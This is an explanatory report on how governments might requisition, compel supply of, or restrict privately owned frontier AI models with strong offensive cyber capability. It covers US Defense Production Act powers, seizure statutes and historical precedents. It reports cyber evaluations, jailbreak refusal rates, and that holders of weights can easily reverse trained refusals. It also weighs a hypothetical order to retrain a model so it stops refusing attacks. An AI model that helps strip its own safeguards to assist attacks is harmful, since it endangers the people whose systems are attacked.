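# State requisition of frontier AI models with offensive cyber capability

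## What a government takes or stops when it acts on a model

State requisition of a frontier AI model means that a government takes possession or use of a privately held model, whether or not the owner agrees, usually for compensation. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time, and a handful of companies own nearly all of them. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Requisition became a practical issue in 2026, when some frontier models became so good at this that governments began to treat them as security assets or threats.

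Seizure is the most forceful of the ways a government can act on a model. A government can ask a company for early access to a model, and the company can decline. It can buy access as any customer does, or press the company to limit the number of users. If a statute authorises it, the government can forbid the company to export the model or give others access (the US export order of June 2026 was an order of this kind), or order the company to serve the state on the state's terms, as the Pentagon threatened to do to the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. It can also send people to the data centre to copy the model or take over the machines that run it. Each measure gives the state something different, and the difference depends on what a model physically is.

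### Weights, API access and safeguards

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell API access, which means the customer sends a request over a network, the company's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. Other developers publish "open" weights for anyone to download. They can then no longer monitor how people use the model, ban abusers or withdraw it. This point is central to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models.

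Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that keep a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company sets a stricter limit for accounts it judges to be higher-risk. Filters and account checks run on the company's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but AISI notes that someone who has the weights can often reverse them easily. A state that has the weights can therefore get nearly all the help the model is able to give, including help the company would block if the state only had API access.

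### Requisition, compelled supply and restriction

Besides requisitioning a model, a government can compel its supply or restrict it. Under compelled supply, the owner must provide the model or work on it, but keeps custody. Under restriction, the owner must not release the model, export it or give access to it. The three differ in who holds the weights, who decides how the model is used, and who can be refused access.

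| State action | Who holds the weights | Who decides on use | Who can be turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | The state, or the owner's machines under state command | The state | The owner cannot turn away the state |
| Compelled supply | The owner | The state for the work it orders, the owner for everything else | The owner cannot turn away the state but still picks its other customers |
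| Restriction | The owner | The owner, inside the limit | The owner must turn away whomever the order covers |

Unlike a ship or a factory, model weights can be copied perfectly, so a state can requisition a model and leave the owner's business running on the original. If the state also wants to be the only user, it has to restrict others' use. Requisition is harder to distinguish from compelled supply when the state takes the use of a model but leaves the hardware where it is. The distinction then depends on custody. It is compelled supply if company engineers run the model and answer the state's requests under an order, and requisition if government staff run it and the company can neither see nor stop what they do.

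Nationalisation goes further than any of these measures because the state takes the whole company, including its debts, staff contracts and future models. In ordinary procurement, the owner can refuse to sell or can set conditions, and the state can then only look for another supplier. General regulation binds every developer of a certain kind of model, for example by requiring them all to test for cyber capability before release. A letter that forbids one company from releasing one model is a restriction.

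### What the models can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested it. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for possible flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. A second copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and interesting. The model found zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash the machine. The thousand runs that found it also produced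 several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total.

An attacker who finds a software flaw still has to write code that exploits it. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. They had not trained the model for this. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a state cannot seize or stop the model's cyber capability without also affecting the commercial product.

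Anthropic held the model back from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven large technology and finance organisations and about forty others that maintain critical infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. It wanted defenders to be able to fix the most important systems before similarly skilled models became common. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine small exploits into a complete chain of attack.

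Security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch of Mythos Preview a PR play, though he also thought the people who panicked about its implications were right. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, in the FreeBSD operating system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports another complaint, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. These objections weaken the claim that Anthropic had something unique, but they are less useful for showing that the capability was small, because Fort tested detection and Anthropic was mainly worried about exploitation.

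Independent tests by AISI support this. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 a month later. But the simulated network was an easy target, with a planted route in and nobody defending it.

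AISI therefore built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It took five months to make, and the builders planted no route for a model to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the network in all 11 of its completed runs and its GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

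AISI ran the test with safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. So the result is better evidence about the models' ability to move through a well-built network than about their ability to get in from outside.

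Real products are harder still. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. It solved 86, where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest tier, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra's capability did not extend to fully hardened targets.

### Why the same skill serves defenders

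Maintainers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and often have to show that it is exploitable before anyone will prioritise it. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. They compare it to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they are now a standard defensive tool. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a staging copy of AISI's own research platform and found a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

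The effect on software at large is already visible. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It is less clear whether defenders will gain more than attackers. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

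A restriction that keeps a model from criminals also keeps it from the people who maintain the software that criminals attack. If a government requisitions the model instead, it gains a tool for finding zero-days, and it can either report each one to the software's maker or keep it for its own use.

### What it takes to run a seized model

To use a model's weights, the state also needs chips and serving software, which spreads the model over many chips and feeds it requests. For cyber work it also needs an outer program that lets the model run commands and look at the results. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter that is 2.8 terabytes, so a state would need ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Any rich country could get that many.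 Serving many agencies at once is harder, and even a model's owner can run short of computing power. In April 2026, one White House objection to wider access for Mythos was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to add users without slowing the service to the government.

Staff are harder to requisition than chips. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of such a lab, argues that much of its most valuable knowledge is in people's heads and that no order can make a researcher try hard. This is one insider's opinion, and it applies mostly to building the next model. Running an existing one surely takes fewer people, though they would still have to know the company's software.

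The problem with seizing a model is that newer ones soon surpass it. jhallard calls forced access to an existing model "a depreciating asset" that would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. A state that seized GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI released it in July 2026 would have had an outdated model by December. In tests, Sol failed every attempt to compromise a network that its successors compromised every time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

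A requisitioned model gradually loses its advantage over targets whose defenders have newer models. A badly defended network that it could take over in April is still vulnerable to it in December if nobody has fixed the network. To keep the advantage, a state needs successor models, and it must either order the owner to keep supplying them or take over the company.

### Three hard cases

A government can have its own copy of a model with the safeguards removed without having requisitioned it. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart ran closed US models with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure full capability, and OpenAI offers approved security users a model version that refuses less. If the company agrees, this is testing or procurement. If the government orders the company to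 build and host the stripped version, it is compelled supply, and the order covers the engineers' labour as well as the model file. It is requisition only when the state takes control of the weights, or of the machines that run them, without needing the owner's consent. The state could then probably remove the refusals itself.

A release that a company delays or narrows because officials asked is harder to classify. In late April 2026 an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic had limited access to the original group by its own choice. An objection that works and an order look the same to an organisation left off the list, but an objection leaves the decision with the owner. It is therefore not a restriction as defined here, even if the owner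 has good reason to fear what follows a refusal. The test is whether the law penalises the company for going ahead.

Requisitioning an open-weight model that people have already downloaded has almost no point, because the state can download it too. Compelled supply could still get the state the developer's help, if the developer is within its reach. A restriction could bind companies that host the model, or stop the next version, but it cannot recall copies on private machines. Attackers are already using such copies. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC on hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models". Open models are still weaker than closed ones. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the best closed models in the same comparison finished it six or seven times. In July 2026 AISI put the leading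 open models it had tested 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A restriction on a closed model therefore has roughly that long before something similar is free to download.

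## Orders to supply: the Defense Production Act

A state that wants to keep using the best models needs their owners to keep supplying them. In the United States, the main law for ordering a company to supply something is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct private industry towards military needs. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, then dropped the threat before any court could rule on it. Anyone assessing what the Act permits therefore has to work from its text, its regulations and a few comparable cases.

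### What remains of the Act

Three of the Act's seven original titles survive. Title I contains the power to compel supply. Title III lets the President pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to gather information, and the Act's expiry date. Recent presidents have often preferred paying companies to compelling them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Biden administration used Title III for munitions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the second Trump administration has used it for minerals and energy.

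Title II once let the government requisition property, but it lapsed in 1953, as a note in the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) confirms. An order under Title I therefore compels supply, and the company keeps the weights.

### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 4511(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023) sets out the main compulsory powers in one sentence. The first, the priority power, lets the President require a company to perform a contract ahead of its other work if he deems the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services.

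The President can also require a company to accept a priority contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. The scope of this power is arguable because it exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A company can argue that Congress only wanted to stop suppliers from avoiding priority by refusing government orders, and did not intend to let the President commission new products. The government can reply that "capable" covers more than what a company already sells.

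The last power is allocation. The President can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in any manner and on any conditions he deems necessary or appropriate. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. The day after the Pentagon made its threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed how these powers apply to AI in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used allocation since Korea and describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

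Congress added the word "services" to the allocation clause only in 1991. Without that word, the government would have a harder case, because API access is a service.

The U.S. Code (2021) also defines "national defense" broadly, to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An order to search power stations' software for flaws would therefore qualify as easily as an order to attack a foreign network.

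Two limits matter for AI companies. First, the priority and acceptance powers do not cover employment contracts, so the President can order Anthropic to do a job but cannot order a particular researcher to work for the government. Nothing in section 4511 stops that researcher from resigning. Second, the government may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in that market. The second limit could apply if the government wanted to reserve a model for its own agencies and a few chosen defenders, provided that a model counts as a "material".

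That second limit is probably weak in practice. President Trump made the finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020 and for meat and poultry a month later, and President Biden made it for infant-formula ingredients in 2022.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The risk of prison would matter more to a frontier AI company's executives than the fine, which would be negligible for the company.

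### How a company can refuse

The President has delegated his Title I powers over industrial resources to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies put priority ratings on their own orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15* (2025), a "rated order" is either a DO order, which goes ahead of all unrated work, or a DX order, which goes ahead of both DO orders and unrated work. A Commerce directive can outrank either. A rated order has to give a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count as one.

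A company that accepts a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. Many AI companies rent computing power, so a rated order to one of them could also oblige a cloud provider to serve that company ahead of other customers.

By default, a company must accept every rated order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders or impose different terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists the exceptions, and the 2025 edition keeps them. They were written with factories in mind, but several fit an AI model surprisingly well.

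| Ground for rejecting a rated order | What it could cover in the case of a frontier model |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment | A usage policy that every customer has to accept |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | A retrained version, or the weights themselves if the company sells only API access |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | A model that staff use in-house and no customer has received |
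| The supplier cannot deliver by the date, in which case it must offer the earliest date it can meet | A shortage of chips, unless lower-ranked customers are the cause |

A supplier can easily lose the own-use ground for refusing a rated order. If it has sold some of an item, it must accept rated orders at least up to the amount it sold in the past two years. Once Anthropic had let outside organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, it could hardly have told the Pentagon that the model was for internal use only. To keep this exception, a company has to withhold the model from all outsiders, including the defenders who would benefit from it most.

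All these grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". They protect a company from an agency acting alone, but the Commerce Department can remove them. The company then has to argue that the order goes beyond the Act itself.

Companies have fifteen working days to answer a DO order and ten to answer a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can shorten these deadlines to twelve hours, or to six if the hazard has already occurred.

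### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a company can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic refused the new terms. Other leading AI companies reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted them for classified work too.

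On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to sign new terms. If it refused, he said, he would invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The deadline was much shorter than the ten working days a company normally gets to answer even a DX order, but Hegseth was threatening to use the Act and had not placed an order under it.

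The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets US agencies exclude a supplier from government contracts on security grounds. Hegseth had already been calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk when he threatened to compel its services. Rozenshtein found the two positions hard to reconcile, since it is odd to claim that the country's defence depends on a supplier dangerous enough to exclude.

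President Biden had already applied the Act to AI in Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, which required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety test results and model weights. That order relied on Title VII, the Act's information-gathering power, and left companies free to decide what to build and whom to serve, but some Republicans still called it overreach.

Hegseth was most likely threatening Title I, which is far more coercive. Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but otherwise helps the government little, because the power to demand a report does not imply that the government can also demand a product.

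### One model, three orders

The dispute came six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it concerned weapons and surveillance rather than hacking. The same legal questions would arise for a cyber model if, for example, the Pentagon wanted Mythos Preview for attacks on foreign networks, Anthropic's terms forbade this, and the model refused some of the requests.

The mildest order would require Anthropic to run the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers, under the terms that those customers accept. The government would almost certainly win a dispute over such an order. Its reading follows the text of the priority clause and is backed by decades of routine use. Anthropic's best reply is that Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so there are no ordinary orders for the government's to take priority over. This reply is weak, because outside organisations already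 had access. Nor could Anthropic reject the order for lack of chips if other customers were using them, since a conflict with lower-ranked orders is not a valid ground for rejection.

#### Supply without usage terms

If the Pentagon orders the same model, with its weights unchanged but without the contractual ban on attacking networks, the legal result depends largely on whether this is the same product on different terms or a different product.

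The government would argue that the product is the same because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract differs. It could use the priority power to have Commerce set aside Anthropic's right to insist on its regular terms. Or it could use the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. That wording seems to describe what the Pentagon wants.

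Anthropic would say that the restrictions on Claude are part of the product, and that it offers no customer an unrestricted version. It could add that allocation means dividing up a limited supply, and that the Pentagon could already buy as much of the service as it needed. On this view, the order would not address a shortage, and the government would be using a rationing power to rewrite a contract it had signed.

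Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. The government does seem to have a slightly stronger case. The clause's wording supports it, but it has little history to cite, since rationing copper among manufacturers is very different from telling one company which of its conditions a customer may ignore.

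A harder case would be an order to switch off Anthropic's filters and account checks. Removing them would change more than contract terms, but it would not change the trained model. AI companies already relax such safeguards for government testers and some approved security users. The more often a company does this, the harder it is to argue that it does not supply an unfiltered service.

#### Retraining without safeguards

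In the most demanding order, the Pentagon would tell Anthropic to retrain Mythos Preview so that it no longer refuses to attack. Retraining would produce new weights, and the resulting model looks much more like a new product. This raises the question of whether the Act lets the government order a company to make something it does not make.

Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broad view that they can force companies to accept contracts for products outside their ordinary range. He thinks the Act's text does not go that far. If Congress had meant to grant such a power, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations partly support him, since by default a company can reject an order for an item it does not supply.

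The government's best textual argument is that retraining could count as a service, because the definition of "services" includes any effort needed to develop a "critical technology item". But the U.S. Code defines a critical technology item as "materials" that use or derive from a critical technology, so the government would have to show that a model counts as materials. It might avoid this by relying on a broader part of the definition of "services", which covers work for "other national defense programs and activities". Even if retraining is a service, it would remain unclear whether the President can order it from a company that has never offered it to anyone.

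Courts could resolve the doubt with the major-questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous text. In early 2026 the Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine fits less naturally here, because the Defense Production Act is openly a law for directing the economy and Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. The Pentagon might also say that an order to one company about one model is a small matter, but a reading of the act that lets the President have Claude rebuilt would presumably let him have any American product redesigned. The major-questions objection grows stronger the further an order moves from priority access to something already on sale.

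The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning, according to Rozenshtein, that Congress had decided against granting the power the FBI wanted. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that lets courts fill gaps but confers no power of its own to order production. The Pentagon would start from a better position because the Defense Production Act grants that power. The cases still help Anthropic because they suggest that judges may balk at making a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

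Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech, restricted by the First Amendment. If a company makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to undo those choices would force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument looks weaker for a cyber model than for a public chatbot. If the model writes attack code for government staff on a closed network, nobody is likely to mistake the code for Anthropic's opinion. Anthropic would reply that the speech at issue is its own decision about what the model should refuse, and there is no settled rule for choosing between these positions.

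Anthropic would probably defeat an order to retrain, and its statutory argument is stronger than its constitutional one. Even if it lost, its engineers could still leave. The Pentagon might instead order the weights and have its own staff remove the refusals, but Anthropic does not sell the weights, so it could again object that the order demands an item it does not supply.

#### What the company would do on receiving an order

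An executive who refused would risk prosecution. Bullock therefore thinks the likely course is to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. This works reasonably well against an order to retrain, which takes time to carry out, but less well against an order to drop usage terms, because the Pentagon could use the model for an operation the terms had prohibited before a judge could rule.

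The government may not need to win in court. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation, because everyone involved knows that the power might exist. Legal uncertainty helps officials, since a company has to weigh the chance of losing as well as the cost of litigation.

### Expiry and the proposed replacement

The Act may soon lapse. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that funds the government through 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the Act to the same date. Unless Congress extends it again, the President will then lose both the Title I power to compel supply and the information power that Biden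 used.

A longer renewal is before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would keep the Defense Production Act in force until 30 September 2031. Members of both parties introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have added the same language to the annual defence bill.

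Some of the changes would narrow the President's power. The bill deletes "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so he would have to deem an order necessary rather than just appropriate. He would still make that judgment himself, and courts may largely defer to him. The bill makes a similar cut to his power to obtain information, which would make a reporting rule like Biden's somewhat harder to defend. It also limits any control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

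The bill also requires a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as restricting all of Title I, which would be a major change. But the bill puts the condition in the subsection on general distribution in the civilian market. Read literally, the condition would not apply to an order that makes one company serve the Pentagon, so Hegseth could have made the same threat without a declared emergency.

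The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. Companies could challenge an order only in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, so Anthropic could no longer ask a local trial judge for an emergency order. Agencies with delegated powers could waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If frontier models count as critical technologies, an agency could waive the rule that lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Doing so now requires a direction from Commerce. The company would then have to rely on the statute alone, and the bill's changes to Title I leave open whether the President can order a product that its maker has never sold.

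## Seizure under emergency powers, compulsory licences and compensation

A company that defies an order under the Defense Production Act faces a fine, and its executives may go to prison, but it keeps the model weights. The government needs some other legal authority to take them, because the Act no longer authorises seizure.

### Title II, the requisition power that lapsed

Title II of the 1950 Act covered "equipment, supplies, or component parts", along with the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. Section 201(a), as enacted, let the President requisition such property if he found that it was needed for national defence and that the need was too urgent to allow for delay or another source. He first had to exhaust other ways of getting the property on fair terms, and the government had to pay for what it took.

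Many provisions of the Defense Production Act follow the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). President Truman signed the Act in September 1950, but Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* that Truman did not use its full powers until China entered the Korean War that November. Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953, four weeks before the armistice.

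A frontier model would have fitted Title II fairly well, since the government could have called the weights a component part of a cyber system. The condition about other sources would have been harder to meet. Anthropic could have told the President to buy OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 instead, and he would then have had to show that only Claude Mythos Preview met the need.

### Seizure powers still in force

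Several other seizure laws survive. Congress wrote all of them before frontier models existed, and most of them concern factories.

| Power | When it applies | What the government can take | Do weights on a server fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3816 of Title 50 | At any time, if a company refuses or fails to fill a national-security order | The company's plant, mine or other facility | Doubtful, because the order must be for "articles or materials" |
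| Section 4882 of Title 10 | In war or when war is imminent, if a company refuses an order | A plant that can make arms or military supplies | Somewhat better, if software counts as "necessary supplies" |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act, radio | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and their equipment | No |
| Section 706, wire | War or threat of war | Wire communication facilities and their equipment | The network link fits, the model probably does not |
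| Eminent domain | When a statute authorises it, for public use | Mostly land and buildings | The data centre fits, the file does not |

#### Seizing a plant

*Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. § 3816), the broadest of these powers, requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It lets the President order goods that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, if he decides that national security requires prompt delivery. If the producer refuses the order, or tries to fill it but fails to deliver on time or to the right quality, the President can take immediate possession of its plant and have an agency run it. The government must pay a fair rent for the plant, and anyone who wilfully disobeys the order risks three years in prison.

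The main difficulty is whether a model is an "article". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and did not cover digital files sent into the United States over the internet. Section 3816 is a different law, and the government could demand the weights on a physical drive, but Anthropic would cite the case. An order for API access would have an even weaker legal basis, because section 3816 does not mention services.

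If a court accepted that a model is an article, the government would have a stronger case under section 3816 than under the Defense Production Act, which may not cover a product the company has never made. Section 3816 treats a facility as capable of producing something if the President determines that it can be "readily converted" to produce it. An order for a version of Mythos Preview that does not refuse to attack might meet that test, because retraining uses the same machines and mostly the same staff.

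As a further check, the President must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and then wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block it. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive action on its own, so this veto is probably invalid, but a court might still enforce the notice and the wait. Long recesses do not count towards the 60 days, so the wait could last long enough for a model to lose much of its lead over its rivals.

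Section 4882, in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, is worded more broadly but applies in fewer situations. It covers "necessary products or materials", and lets the government seize a plant that makes, or could readily be adapted to make, arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". Software that the armed forces rely on could plausibly count as a supply. But the government can use this power only during war or when war is imminent, and only after the owner has refused an order. The section does not define "imminent", and judges would be reluctant to second-guess a President who said that war was close. Another clause, in Title 50, covers factories that make ships or war material for the navy.

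During the Second World War, the government used an earlier plant-seizure law against Ken-Rad, a technology company that made radio tubes in Owensboro, Kentucky. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), the company challenged an order in which President Roosevelt had found that a labour dispute threatened to interrupt its production. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky upheld the seizure. The Army had to hold the factory to secure a steady supply of tubes, whereas a government that wants an AI model needs access to the developer's facilities only long enough to copy a file.

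These laws also cover only the company's own plant. An AI company that rents computing power may keep the model's weights in a cloud provider's data centre. The government would then have to argue that the rented machines are a "facility" of the AI company, or place its order with the cloud provider, which did not produce the model.

#### Taking over a network

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities or put them under government control. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes these powers as sweeping and perhaps troubling. Under the U.S. Code, he can use them over radio in any national emergency he proclaims. Congress extended them to wire communication weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. To use them there, he must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a wave of criminal hacking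 would not be enough.

API access travels by wire, and the Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities "incidental to" the transmission. The government could argue that a server which receives requests and returns answers is such a facility. The company would reply that the server's job is to compute the answer, and that the government's reading would make every computer connected to the internet a wire facility. The company has the better argument. The same clause lets the President suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for these facilities, so Congress presumably meant the telephone and telegraph businesses the Commission regulates.

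The President could more easily close the data centre's network connection, which is plainly a wire facility. That would stop the company from serving customers but would not give the state the model, so it would be a restriction rather than a requisition. A U.S. Attorney General's opinion concludes that a President who may take over radio stations may instead leave them with their owners and control what they transmit. If section 706 did cover a model's servers, the same reasoning would let him decide which requests the model answers and for whom.

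#### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is a government's power to take property for public use in return for compensation. Federal agencies can use this power only where Congress has authorised it, and the standing authorisations mostly cover land and buildings. The Army could take a data centre permanently or for a fixed period. The computers inside would be harder to take unless a court treated them as part of the building, and the model's weights cannot count as land. The owner could delete or move the weights before the government took possession, unless a judge forbade it.

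### The navy and radio in 1917

The United States has taken over a new technology in wartime before, under a statute that expressly allowed it. According to a note in the U.S. Code, section 2 of the Radio Act of 1912 let the President close any licensed radio station in time of war, public peril or disaster, or authorise the government to use it with just compensation. On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Wilson ordered the navy to take over the stations it needed. The navy ran dozens of commercial stations, and the government made amateurs close down and dismantle theirs.

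Patents were a bigger obstacle than the stations' owners. Rival companies held patents that prevented one another from making the best vacuum tubes. The government promised to protect its suppliers against infringement claims, and the suppliers began to use one another's inventions. After the war the navy wanted to keep control of radio, but Congress refused, and the government returned the stations to their owners in 1920.

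Wilson was in a much stronger position to seize radio stations than a President would be to seize a frontier model today. Congress had specified five years earlier what the President could seize and when, and everyone who took out a radio licence knew about the condition. Developers do not need a federal licence to train or run a model, so no licence carries a similar condition. The navy also had its own stations and trained operators in 1917, whereas a government that seized a model might have few people who knew how to run it.

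### Seizure without a statute

If no statute fits, a President might rely on his constitutional authority to order a company to hand over its model weights. Truman claimed that authority when he seized the steel mills, and the leading judgment on such seizures is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three.

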